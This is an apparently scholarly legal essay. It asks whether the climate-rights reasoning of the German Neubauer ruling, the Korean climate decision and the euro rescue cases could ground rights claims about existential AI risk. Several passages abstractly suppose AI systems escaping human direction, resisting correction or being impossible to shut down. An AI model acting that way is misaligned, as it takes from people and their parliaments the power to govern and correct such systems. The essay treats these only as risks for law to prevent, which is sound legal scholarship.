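# Intergenerational rights in climate judgments as an analogy for existential AI risk

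## When a future catastrophe counts as a rights impact

Human rights law deals mostly with harm that has happened or is about to happen, but climate cases have led courts to look further ahead. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held in *Neubauer* that a law setting emission limits up to 2030 violated young people's rights because it pushed heavy burdens into the years after 2030 without planning for them. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Switzerland's weak climate policy breached the right to respect for private and family life.

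Many researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. If a law that permits emissions today can violate a young person's rights because of what happens after 2030, perhaps a law that permits dangerous AI development can too.

Soon after the 2021 ruling, German lawyers began asking whether its reasoning applied beyond climate. Geiger, in *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, a law student's survey of what followed, notes that scholars considered applying it to public debt and social insurance. The Berlin law professor Helmut Aust (2022), in *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate*, wondered whether the duty to cooperate with other countries, which the court derived for the climate, might also hold for nuclear security, migration or pandemics, but he advised against sweeping conclusions. The court had relied on Article 20a of the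 German constitution, which obliges the state to protect "the natural foundations of life and animals" and does not mention technology.

A rights impact is an effect on people that the law treats as touching a protected right, whether or not a court finally finds a breach. A police search with a valid warrant is a rights impact: it touches the privacy of the home, and it is lawful. (European Union law on the duties of companies has a defined term of its own, "adverse human rights impact", for the harm that companies must look for and prevent.)

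It is less obvious that something that has not happened yet can have such an effect. The Federal Constitutional Court did not turn the climate complaints away on the ground that a risk of harm is not harm, an argument any government can make. It held that a law can conflict with the constitution even if it only begins to endanger rights as it takes effect over the years, and certainly "where a course of events, once embarked upon, can no longer be corrected". The passage concerns only whether the court would hear the complaints, not whether they would succeed. Still, since nobody can correct an extinction, it may be the most useful sentence in the case for anyone thinking about AI.

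### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction means the death of all humans. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control, whether or not anyone dies.

Writers on AI often use "existential risk", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined, for both human extinction and other outcomes they consider comparably bad. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use Bostrom's definition, which includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cite surveys in which AI researchers gave a single probability, 19 percent, to humanity losing control of advanced AI, with extinction or something similarly bad as the result.

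The United States Congress used a narrower definition. John Bliss reports in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 ties existential risk to outcomes that would result in human extinction. That definition would exclude a world in which AI systems make every decision and eight billion people live on in comfort.

Courts must distinguish between the two outcomes because they affect different rights. Extinction affects the right to life, which all three main legal texts protect. Under the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, anyone whose basic rights are at stake can complain to the Federal Constitutional Court. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states, people can take a state to the court in Strasbourg once the national courts have turned them down. The International Covenant on Civil and Political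 Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, covers most of the world, but the committee supervising it cannot enforce its findings.

Loss of control does not fall as obviously under an existing right. People might remain healthy and safe but lose the ability to govern themselves. Article 20 of the Basic Law provides that "All state authority is derived from the people", as translated in *Basic Rights*, a poster from bpb, Germany's civic education agency. The Covenant gives citizens a right to take part in public affairs, and a protocol to the European Convention guarantees free elections. But disputes under those two provisions usually concern barred candidates and fraudulent vote counts. After a loss of control, elections might continue as before, while parliaments passed laws that no longer governed the systems that mattered.

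Sir Geoffrey Vos (2024) raised a milder version of this concern in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales. He described AI and climate change as two new situations that call for rethinking fundamental rights. His concern about AI was decision-making. European rules already give people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but an official can satisfy those rules by signing a long list of benefit decisions that a machine has prepared. As machines improve, there will be neither time nor money to check the list. Vos expected lawyers and judges to face the same pressure, and asked what would happen to decisions that depend on human empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents.

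Vos was not sure that the European Convention helps. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, may not, because an AI might be demonstrably fair and impartial. He was also unsure about Article 8, the right to private life, even on the imaginative reading the Strasbourg judges gave it in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. He thought an effective answer would need a new foundational right, and tentatively suggested a right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy.

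If it is doubtful that the Convention protects human judgment in a single custody case, it will be hard to find an article that supports a claim about control over AI as a whole. Vos did not draw this inference in the lecture, which is not legally binding and did not discuss extinction or systems that resist correction.

Extinction and loss of control also differ in practice. Extinction would leave no one to compensate and no court to hear a claim, so any claim about it has to come beforehand. After a loss of control, there might be many claimants and judges, but perhaps no state able to enforce a judgment.

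In the German ruling, the complainants won on freedom but lost on the protection of life. A claim about loss of control may therefore be closer to the argument that succeeded than a claim about extinction, even though extinction is much worse. This too is an inference, since the court considered only climate change.

### What a state can owe

A defensive right is a right against interference by the state. For example, a tenant can insist that the police stay out of their flat unless the law allows them in.

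A duty to protect requires the state to act against dangers that come from others or from nature. Suppose a private chemical plant leaks fumes over a school. The state has to set emission limits, inspect the plant and shut it down if necessary, even though the state did not make the fumes. Lawyers call this a positive obligation under the European Convention on Human Rights.

An objective duty binds the state even though no individual holds a matching right. For example, Article 20a of Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect animals, but a citizen cannot bring a constitutional complaint about conditions on a pig farm, because no right of her own is at stake. Aust explains that lawyers long understood Article 20a as a goal for the state that individuals could not enforce, and that some dismissed it as constitutional poetry. Individuals still cannot sue on it alone, but since 2021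 the constitutional court has checked whether restrictions of other rights comply with it. An objective duty can therefore matter in a case that somebody brings on the basis of a different right.

### Who could bring the claim

The people with the clearest claim are those who could die. In an extinction, that means everyone alive at the time, which is a problem because courts tend to ask what distinguishes an applicant from the rest of the population. Timing also matters, since a danger forty years away threatens a child's life but hardly an eighty-year-old's. The German judges were fairly lenient about timing and let the climate complaints proceed because they could not rule out that the complainants would live to see the damage.

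Young people could also complain about the lives they will have to lead. In *Neubauer*, the burden that counted was the restrictions the state would have to impose after 2030 to meet its climate obligations, not heat or flooding. Aust stresses that the court reasoned from the rights of younger generations living now, and not necessarily in the interest of people yet to be born. A teenager in 2021 already held her rights, so the judges only had to ask how the law was affecting her future use of them.

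People not yet born would be by far the largest group affected, and they have the weakest position in court. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state can owe future generations protection, but only as an objective duty, which gives them no right to enforce. Extinction raises a further problem that climate change mostly does not. Children will presumably be born in 2080 and live in whatever climate they find, but if humanity goes extinct in 2060, those children will never exist, and it is hard to say whose rights were affected. Loss of control is more like climate change in this respect, since people could be born into it and live their whole lives without self-government.

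### Five questions for every case

Whether any of these claimants can succeed depends on who is harmed, how likely the harm must be, whether present conduct makes it impossible to prevent later, who owes the duty, and how strictly the court reviews what the state has done. A claim about AI could be strong on some of these points and fail on one.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires that a complainant's own right be at stake. It turned away two environmental associations acting as "advocates of nature", according to its press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). The European Court of Human Rights similarly requires applicants to have victim status, meaning that the state's conduct must personally affect them.

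Likelihood is the hard part to establish for AI. Where the science of an environmental danger is uncertain, the German legislature must heed mere indications of serious or irreversible harm, provided they are reliable enough. This rule comes from Article 20a, so it does not automatically extend to software. Druzin and colleagues want the precautionary principle to play the same role for AI. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They accept that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction and say only that it is not zero. It is unclear how judges would handle a small and disputed probability of an enormous loss. Legal standards such as "probable cause" are not defined as percentages, and some of the lawyers Bliss interviewed worried that judges have little training in quantitative subjects.

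Irreversibility depends on what the state has allowed. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air once a car or power station has released it. Similarly, once a company publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, nobody can recall all the copies. But a government that has permitted a large training run can, at least in principle, withdraw the permission a month later.

Article 1 of the Basic Law, in the English text on the Legislationline database, makes basic rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the judiciary. It does not list companies, which build the most capable AI systems, many of them outside Europe. Vos noted that no single country can solve either climate change or AI risk, since the climate would keep warming even if Switzerland cut its emissions to net zero. The Federal Constitutional Court had already held that Germany cannot escape its own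 responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere.

How strictly a court reviews a complaint can by itself decide the case. If the state restricts a freedom, it has to show that the restriction is proportionate. If the complaint is that the state has protected people too little, the German court steps in only where the legislature has done nothing, has chosen measures that are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or has fallen significantly short of the goal. Because private firms do most AI development, a complaint about it falls by default under the duty to protect, where the legislature has the most discretion. A claimant would have a much stronger case if she could show that the state's own law restricts her freedom, now or in the future.

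### How existential risk reached the lawyers

The effort to bring existential risk into law is recent and small. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, interviewed 53 people involved in it and sat in on 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project. Students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded this non-profit in 2020. The group first worked on engineered pandemics and turned to AI as openings for legal and political action appeared. It hired a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to work on test cases, then moved them towards advising on legislation.

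The advocates' ideas include suing an AI laboratory to stop the release of a risky product and having courts recognise future generations as legal persons with a right to life. Bliss calls *Neubauer* perhaps the most striking sign that judges will enforce provisions on future generations, and cites a count of 81 national constitutions that mention them. This evidence justifies interest more than confidence. The advocates seem to know this, as they repeatedly told Bliss that establishing such rights would not mean that anyone enforced them.

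Critics say that the movement draws attention away from people who are suffering now and towards the fantasies of rich donors. Bliss calls that picture shallow and inaccurate, but is not neutral, having joined the group's strategic discussions during the study. Clients usually keep their lawyers in check by giving them instructions, which future people cannot do. For this reason, some of the advocates doubted that they could claim to "represent" future generations at all. One thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the prevailing values of people alive today, given how badly people judge unlikely dangers. A judge might find that view hard to accept from someone asking a court to overrule an elected parliament.

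Academics have started to supply the legal arguments. Arvidsson's doctoral thesis (2023) examined court injunctions against catastrophic risks from technology and compared the obstacles with those in climate litigation. Druzin and colleagues, writing in early 2025, make the fullest case that states already have a duty under international law to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the right to life read together with the precautionary principle. They found that existing AI rules dealt with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, but did not confront extinction. In their view, even the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to switch certain systems off, did not address that risk directly. They acknowledge that AI affects many other rights, but they base their argument on the threat to life, so it gives little help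 to people who survive a loss of control over AI.

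## Neubauer: burdens postponed to the young

Eight judges of the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on four complaints in *Neubauer*, brought by 45 people and two environmental associations. The official English text is *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Ten of the people were German children and teenagers. Nine lived on German islands or near the coast, and some of them feared for a family farm or hotel. Twelve lived in Bangladesh and three in Nepal.

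The complainants objected to the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and a table set out how much each of six sectors, such as transport and farming, could emit until then. The Act had no table for the years after 2030. The government was to draw one up in 2025 as an ordinance, a regulation that ministers issue, and parliament would be taken to consent if it said nothing for six sitting weeks.

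The judges unanimously left the 2030 target in place. But they held that the Act violated the fundamental rights of the complainants living in Germany because it lacked adequate rules for the years from 2031. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to add those rules, and the Act stayed in force in the meantime. Minnerop (2021) explains in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets* that the court can keep an unconstitutional law in force when striking it down would take the country even further from what the constitution requires.

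Parliament did more than the judges had asked. According to Minnerop, the government announced new targets within two weeks of the decision's publication, and by the end of August 2021 the law required cuts of 65 percent by 2030 and 88 percent by 2040, with climate neutrality by 2045 instead of 2050. The ruling alone does not explain the higher 2030 target, because Germany also had a general election that September, and climate protection was one of the main themes.

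### Why the claim about life and health failed

The complainants relied mainly on the state's duty to protect life, health and property. The judges held for the first time that this duty covers climate change, but they found no breach. They applied the usual lenient test for such duties and gave examples of what would fail it.

The judges explained that a strategy would be manifestly unsuitable if it reduced emissions without aiming at climate neutrality, because warming continues until net emissions stop. The Act did aim at neutrality. A strategy would be completely inadequate if it let climate change run its course and relied on adaptation alone, such as higher dykes and cooler cities. Germany was not doing that either.

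The court still had to decide whether the Act fell significantly short of the goal of protecting life and health. The complainants argued that only limiting warming to 1.5°C would protect them. They could point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research, which had recently lowered the level of warming at which it rated the risk of crossing tipping points as high, from 4°C to 2.5°C. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which ice sheets or forests change abruptly and often for good. The judges described these findings at length, but thought that the remaining uncertainty left the choice of target to parliament. They also could not rule out that adaptation would protect health in Germany well enough even at 2°C. Two studies for government bodies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52 percent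 by 2030, short of the promised 55 percent, but the judges replied that there was still time to close the gap.

Some complainants also claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living", derived from human dignity. The judges left open whether the constitution contains such a right. They said that, in any case, the state had not failed to avert threats of "catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", a phrase from the court's earlier decision on the Large Hadron Collider. Germany had ratified the 2015 Paris climate agreement and passed a law with concrete targets. It seems that a government that has made a serious start has usually done enough to meet its duty to protect.

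### How an emission today restricts freedom after 2030

The complainants won on a different argument, based on the general freedom of action in Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, which covers practically anything a person may choose to do. The judges observed that practically everything people do releases carbon dioxide, directly or indirectly. Their examples included heating, cooking, putting up a building and wearing clothes, since clothing and footwear account for about 8 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

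The planet warms roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, because the gas stays in the air and nobody knows how to remove it on a large scale. Any limit on temperature therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the carbon budget is the amount that can still be emitted within that limit.

Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to take climate action, and parliament had made the Paris limit, well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, the basis of the Act. The judges treated that limit as the standard the constitution now requires. Climate action does not automatically override every other interest under Article 20a, but it gains weight as climate change worsens. Once the carbon budget is used up, the state may allow an activity that emits carbon dioxide only if the freedom to carry it out still outweighs climate action, which becomes less likely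 every year.

A generous emissions allowance today leads to harsher restrictions later, and those restrictions will be lawful. A court in 2035 might well uphold a sudden ban on petrol cars that would have seemed outrageous in 2021, because by then the constitution would require something like it. The German Federal Constitutional Court said that the restrictions were "already built into the generosity of the current climate change legislation". It called this an advance interference-like effect, meaning that a present law already irreversibly fixes future restrictions on freedom. The effect operates "not only de facto but also de jure", in law as well as in fact.

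How much freedom people lose also depends on how much time they have to prepare. The judges reasoned that if Germany already had a complete transport system that emitted no carbon dioxide, a ban on all other transport would restrict people little. Without one, the same ban would confine many of them to their neighbourhoods. Building such a system takes many years, and a country that has used most of its carbon budget by 2030 no longer has enough time.

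The court used the same reasoning to reject the objection that the complainants had not yet lost anything. The law already in force created the risk, and a complaint lodged in 2035 might come too late. The restrictions would affect nearly everyone in Germany, but the complainants only had to show that their own freedom was at stake, not that they were worse off than other people.

The judges treated the Act as something close to an interference, so they applied a much stricter test. Minnerop regards this as the creative step in the case. The Act complied with Article 20a, but it also had to be proportionate, and the judges found that it was not. They held that one generation must not use up most of the budget while making little of the effort if the next would then face drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The complainants called that prospect an "emergency stop".

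On this view, fundamental rights are intertemporal guarantees of freedom. They protect freedom over a whole life and forbid the state from shifting burdens one-sidedly onto later years. The judges cited their euro rescue decisions as precedents for the idea that freedom can be spread over time.

The Federal Constitutional Court required parliament only to say early enough how emissions cuts would continue after 2030, so that companies would develop alternatives and people could choose jobs and homes accordingly. It did not order Germany to emit less before then. The court explained in its press release that obliging the government to make one new plan, in 2025, was not enough, and doubted whether a plan from that year would leave people enough time to act on it. Parliament had to set the yearly amounts itself or give ministers detailed criteria, but it did not have to fix every figure up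 to 2050.

### The budget arithmetic

The IPCC estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. For 2°C, the figure was 1,170 gigatonnes. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel, chose a limit of 1.75°C with the same 67 percent chance. It calculated Germany's share from the country's 1.1 percent of the world's population, which gave 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards.

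The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of emissions by 2030. This is more than the whole budget because it includes methane and other gases that the budget leaves out. Carbon dioxide makes up about 88 percent of German emissions, or about 6.2 of the 7 gigatonnes, so Germany would have around half a gigatonne of its budget left at the end of 2030. The allowances for 2030 alone total 543 million tonnes, or roughly 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at that rate the remainder would last little more than a year.

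If anything, the judges' rounding favored parliament. The Act gave no figures for the energy sector in most years. Filling those gaps by linear interpolation brings the table's total closer to 7.4 gigatonnes, which would leave less than 0.2 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide for the years after 2030. Neither calculation includes changes in land use or Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

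All of these figures are uncertain. The IPCC warned that the climate's response to emissions could shift the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, nearly the whole budget for 1.5°C. Uncertainty about past warming and about future emissions of other gases could each shift it by 250. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by another 100. Germany's share is also open to argument, since dividing the budget by population is only one way to share it fairly. The government accepted the IPCC's work as a reliable account of the science but thought the uncertainties too large to draw any conclusions from it.

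The judges found that the Act did not violate Article 20a. Its emission allowances would nearly exhaust the 6.7-gigatonne budget by 2030 without exceeding it, and the judges would not declare a law unconstitutional for coming close to a figure that might be wrong.

The uncertainty did not help the government on proportionality, because the judges did not need to know the exact size of the budget. They pointed out that it could be smaller as easily as larger. Even if it were several gigatonnes larger, Germany would have to start in good time to make the transition without severely restricting people's freedom. If it were smaller, the need to start would be more urgent still. The significant risk of severe restrictions was enough to oblige parliament to contain it.

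The judges were asking for very little, which probably mattered. A court needs to be fairly sure that a factory is dangerous before ordering it to close, but it can order a timetable when the danger is less certain.

### The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal

The fifteen complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about freedom. German restrictions on driving or heating would never apply to them, so German law could not be leaving them to face such restrictions later.

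That left the duty to protect. The Basic Law binds the German state without expressly limiting fundamental rights to German territory. The judges considered it conceivable that Germany owes people abroad some protection from emissions it controls, but they did not decide the point. They said any such duty would differ from the duty owed to people in Germany, because Germany cannot build dykes or redesign sewers in Bangladesh. They also could not assess whether Germany's measures fell significantly short of the goal, since that depended on adaptation measures only the other country could take. Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and passed laws to carry it out, which would have satisfied any duty that existed.

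In *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights*, the environmental lawyer Winter (2021) welcomed the court's openness to claims from abroad but thought it should have taken more account of how dire conditions in the global South already are. The outcome is awkward because those in the greatest physical danger had a weaker argument than people who would have to give up some of the comforts of a rich country.

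### Objections from scholars

Winter also noticed that the judges seem to use the same budget in two ways. They found the figure too uncertain to prove that parliament had done too little for health and the natural foundations of life, but took it as conclusive when they asked whether parliament had distributed freedom fairly over time. The judges have a partial defence, since they repeated in the later passage that nobody could determine the budget exactly, and they demanded only a plan. But Winter still has a point, because they called the risk to freedom significant on the basis of the Advisory Council's calculation, and the risk would look much smaller if the true budget were twice as large.

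Others have accused the court of circular reasoning because it measured the yearly allowances in the Act against the temperature limit in the same Act, and one section of a statute does not normally outrank another. Winter replies that the limit has a quasi-constitutional status because parliament adopted it to carry out its mandate under Article 20a. The judges had argued similarly that parliament may change its climate goal, but not just by setting allowances that miss it. Parliament has to make the change openly, so that the public can see and debate it.

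Another difficulty is whether the state itself was interfering, since companies and households produce most of the emissions. In 1998 the same court rejected a similar argument about sulphur dioxide and dying forests, reasoning that a state that regulates pollution only limits it and does not enable it. Winter thinks the Climate Change Act is different because it allocates definite quantities of emissions to each sector, so the state entitles people to emit and shares responsibility for what follows.

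The complainants asked for protection from heat and floods. Only one of the four complaints expressly raised the burden of later restrictions on freedom in general, and the judges extended the point to the others on their own initiative. Winter remarks that the complainants did not mind, since this led to the stricter climate policy they wanted.

Minnerop is less satisfied with the judgment because, in her view, the court turned the carbon budget into a "freedom budget" that protected people's future opportunities to do things that cause emissions. Put crudely, the young won a fairer share of the remaining emissions. She argues that the court never seriously questioned the 1.75°C limit behind the calculation, and that its approach satisfies neither Article 20a nor a full idea of fairness between generations.

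Winter thinks the judges did not take over parliament's job. The broad duties they announced are vague and leave politicians plenty of room. The order itself was one courts can handle, because it required parliament to fill a gap it had left, using figures of its own choosing.

### South Korea reaches a similar result by another route

In August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea decided a very similar case. Nineteen members of a youth climate group had filed the original complaint in 2020. By the time of the ruling there were 255 complainants in four cases, and 62 of them, counting a twenty-week fetus, were children aged ten or younger (Baek and Ahn, 2025, *2020Hun-Ma389, 2021Hun-Ma1264, 2022Hun-Ma854, 2023Hun-Ma846 (Consolidated)*). Korean law required emissions to fall by at least 35 percent from 2018 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero in 2050, but it gave no figures for the years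 in between.

The Korean judges held unanimously that this gap was unconstitutional. A finding of unconstitutionality takes six votes, and the 2030 target survived because only five judges objected to it. According to Baek and Ahn, they objected that the government had subtracted the carbon absorbed by forests and other sinks from its 2030 figure but not from its 2018 figure, which made the planned cut look larger than it was.

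BIICL's *Shifting the Mitigation Burden* found the Korean ruling considerably aligned with *Neubauer*. The outcomes are almost the same, but the legal reasoning differs. The Korean court assessed the missing targets under Article 35 of the Korean constitution, which gives citizens a right to a healthy and pleasant environment, rather than as an interference with freedom. It asked whether the state had provided at least minimum protection, the same kind of lenient test that defeated the claim about life and health in Germany.

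In Korea the complainants passed the test because the judges made the shifting of burdens part of it. The climate group Plan 1.5 translated the key passages in its *Korean Climate Litigation Decision Analysis Memo* (2024). The judges asked, among other things, whether the legal framework prevented excessive burdens from moving into the future, and they counted both restrictions on emissions and the effects of climate change as burdens. The German argument about freedom covered only the restrictions.

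The judges doubted that politicians would fill the gap on their own. Korea had adopted its first target in 2009, but its emissions kept rising until 2018. The law required the government to review its targets every five years, but the judges expected short-term interests to influence each review. They also held that courts should review such laws much more strictly because future generations have so little say in politics. They quoted a twelve-year-old complainant, who had told the hearing that adults can vote for a president but children cannot, so joining the lawsuit was the only thing left to do.

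Baek and Ahn praise the decision but would have preferred different reasons. They think the court should have looked first at vulnerable people whose rights climate change may be violating now, because it is hard to prove what causes the violation of a future right.

The Korean parliament missed its 28 February 2026 deadline to amend the law, amid political instability and elections. The amendment followed in September 2026, according to *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)*, a case summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation for democracy. It sets targets of 53 to 61 percent by 2035, 69 to 80 percent by 2040 and 84 to 90 percent by 2045.

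### An AI version of the argument

Neither court discussed AI, so any application to it is inference.

A complaint that the state has failed to protect people from extinction by AI would resemble the claim that failed in *Neubauer* and would meet the same lenient test. The complainant would be better placed than the climate complainants in two respects. The judges relied heavily on adaptation when they found German health policy sufficient, and nobody can adapt to extinction. They also said that a climate strategy that does not aim at neutrality is manifestly unsuitable, however many emissions it saves. By the same logic, a body of AI law that deals only with privacy and discrimination would be manifestly unsuitable for preventing extinction. But the complainant would first have to establish that the danger exists, whereas nobody disputed the danger of climate change in *Neubauer*. A government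 could also point to any rule on human oversight as a start, which may be all that the test requires.

A claim about loss of control is closer to the argument about freedom, but the advance interference-like effect concerns restrictions that the state itself will have to impose, not those imposed by AI systems outside human direction. A court would probably treat the systems' actions as a danger from others, so the claim would again fall under the state's duty to protect.

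The closest match is a less dramatic case, in which a government regulates too late and has to impose emergency controls. Suppose parliament lets companies develop and sell ever more capable AI systems without a plan for keeping them under control. Researchers need years to develop reliable safeguards, just as engineers need years to develop carbon-free transport. In the meantime, hospitals, employers and public offices come to depend on the systems. Then something goes badly wrong, and the state has to act to protect lives. Without tested safeguards, it has only crude methods. It might ban private ownership of powerful computers, monitor what people run on other computers, and switch off services that millions of people need for work.

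A lawyer for a fifteen-year-old could say that today's law already contains this emergency stop. The freedoms at stake would include the choice of occupation, private communication and the general freedom of action. The lawyer could also ask for the same modest remedy as in *Neubauer*: parliament would set a timetable early, specifying the safeguards companies must have before each further step. Some uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive need not defeat the claim, since better planning would be sensible whether they arrive in five years or thirty.

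This argument is respectable, but it lacks much of the support the original had. AI has no counterpart to the carbon budget. Computing power is measurable, but nobody has identified a total at which people lose control of AI, and better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computing can achieve. Published model weights are as hard to recall as carbon dioxide, but every tonne of carbon dioxide does similar harm, whereas a thousand published models might do none and the next one a great deal.

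Time is a better candidate, since the German judges themselves treated the time left for the transition as a key factor. But they could estimate that time because they knew roughly when the carbon budget would run out. AI has no such date, so a complainant cannot show what share of the available time another year of permissive law uses up.

The constitutional duty is also weaker for AI risk. The German Federal Constitutional Court held that unchecked climate change would conflict primarily with Article 20a, and also with the duty to protect life. Some AI catastrophes might destroy the natural foundations of life, and a lawyer could try to bring those under Article 20a. For most others, only the duty to protect life remains, and the court confirmed in the same judgment that parliament may choose how to fulfil it. If the constitution does not dictate what parliament must do in an emergency,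 it is hard to say that today's law already legally determines the later restrictions, though it may at most make them more likely.

Climate restrictions were also certain to come. The judges noted that people would have to stop nearly all emissions eventually, whether gradually or abruptly. AI, by contrast, might never require an emergency stop if safeguards turn out to be easy or progress slows.

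The Climate Change Act allocated quantities of emissions, and for Winter this made the state responsible. Laws on AI typically attach conditions to things that companies could otherwise do freely, which is closer to the sulphur dioxide case that the complainants lost. Many of the companies are also outside Germany. The judges did not accept other countries' emissions as an excuse for Germany, but Germany produces almost 2 percent of the world's total, and each German tonne counts. A country in which nobody builds the most dangerous systems has no comparable contribution to reduce. The ruling on Bangladesh and Nepal also limits the analogy, because people who live outside the countries that host the leading companies could not use the argument about freedom there. Those countries' emergency laws would not apply to them.

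The Korean reasoning would suit an AI claim better in one respect, because it does not depend on future restrictions by the state. The judges counted the harm itself among the burdens that a law may not push into the future. Loss of control or extinction could therefore count as such a burden. But the Korean judges assessed the danger by "scientific facts" and "international standards", and they could rely on an express right to a healthy environment and a net-zero date that parliament had written into law.

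The German judges also had a target that parliament had chosen, and they said that turning the open wording of Article 20a into figures is not, in principle, the courts' task. No German statute sets a maximum acceptable risk of losing control over AI. Parliament could adopt a goal, for example that nobody may operate a system that people cannot reliably shut down. If it then let companies move away from that goal for years without a plan, judges could hold it to the goal, as they did with the Paris limit. Making parliament adopt such a goal would be much harder, and *Neubauer* gives little help with that, because the climate goal was already in the Act in 2021.

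## The euro rescue cases: powers that may not be given away

Between 2011 and 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court issued the four euro rulings that the *Neubauer* judges later cited on freedom over time. The disputes concerned loans to Greece, a permanent rescue fund for the euro and a European Central Bank plan to buy government bonds. The citation is modest, since it begins with "see also", appears where the judges were still deciding whether to hear the climate complaints, and refers to rulings by the court's other panel of eight judges. But the euro cases are worth reading in their own right, because in them the court considered when a state has given away so much power that its citizens no longer govern themselves, which is close to what loss of control over AI would mean.

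### What the complainants challenged

In April 2010 Greece asked for help with its debts. The other euro countries promised up to 80 billion euros in loans, and the International Monetary Fund another 30 billion. In May Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, authorised the finance ministry to guarantee 22.4 billion euros as the German share. Later that month it added guarantees of up to 147.6 billion for other euro countries that might need help. Paying out on all these guarantees would have cost Germany about 170 billion euros, well over half of a year's federal budget. Five professors and the politician Peter Gauweiler complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (2011).

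The rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), was larger and had no end date. Its members subscribed 700 billion euros of capital, and Germany's share of 27.1464 percent came to 190.0248 billion. Gauweiler and four of the five professors complained again, alongside many new complainants. One complaint was brought by 11,693 people. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) had to decide whether to stop the federal president from signing the German statutes that approved the treaty.

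Some complainants also argued that the rescues would cause inflation and so damage their property. The judges ruled that argument inadmissible but admitted the claim that parliament was losing control of the budget, which they treated as a claim about the right to vote.

### How the right to vote came to limit parliament

Article 38 of the Basic Law gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag. On a narrow reading, the state respects this right if it runs elections properly. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the running of elections in 2009, when it held that Germany should not have used voting computers in the 2005 federal election.

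Since its ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the court has also read Article 38 more broadly. On this reading, the article protects citizens against a parliament that hands over so many of its powers that the people they elect can no longer decide anything important. A voter can bring a complaint when there is a clear danger that the present or a future Bundestag will lose its powers in a way that makes it impossible, "legally or de facto", for it to represent the will of the people.

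According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2014), except where an EU body exceeds its powers, the "right to democracy" applies only when a measure affects the democratic principles that Article 79(3) of the Basic Law protects even from constitutional amendment. Citizens therefore cannot use the right to have judges review majority decisions in general. But if a measure violates those principles, no majority in parliament can approve it.

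The budget falls within this protected core because almost everything a state does costs money. A parliament that no longer decides on revenue and spending can still debate, but it mostly carries out what others have decided.

### What parliament may not sign

In 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court limited the international guarantees that parliament may accept. Parliament may not hand over its responsibility for the budget through imprecise authorisations. It may not submit to a mechanism that could impose incalculable burdens without its prior consent. It also may not agree to an automatic guarantee that it cannot control once triggered, unless the guarantee has strict conditions and limited effects. Parliament must approve each large rescue separately and keep some influence over how the money is spent. The court later stressed that parliament also needs enough information to judge the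 consequences of its approval.

One of the passages that the climate judges cited comes from the 2014 judgment. In it, the court said that judges must make sure that the democratic process stays open, so that a new majority can decide differently, and that "an irreversible legal prejudice to future generations is avoided".

A parliament may still bind its successors in some ways. In 2009 Germany wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution, which limits how much later governments can borrow. The judges approved of such rules because a parliament that gives up some freedom to borrow now may preserve its successors' freedom to act.

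The judges were much stricter about control than about money. They deferred to parliament on the size of the guarantees and the likelihood of having to pay, and said they would step in only if it had manifestly overstepped an extreme limit. That might happen if parliament effectively lost its power over the budget for a considerable time. Neither 170 billion nor 190 billion euros crossed that limit. The judges did not make their own forecasts to check parliament's.

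The cases changed the law on parliamentary control. The 2010 statute only obliged the government to try to reach agreement with parliament's budget committee before giving a guarantee. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the statute was constitutional only if it required the government to obtain the committee's consent first, except in urgent cases. Breidthardt (2011), in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*, reported that the court did not want its ruling mistaken for a "blank cheque" for later rescues.

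The ESM passed in a similar way. Parts of its treaty could be read as allowing the fund to demand more from Germany than its agreed share. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused to block the treaty, but allowed Germany to ratify it only with a safeguard binding under international law. Two weeks later, all the members declared that no provision could oblige a country to pay more than its share without its consent.

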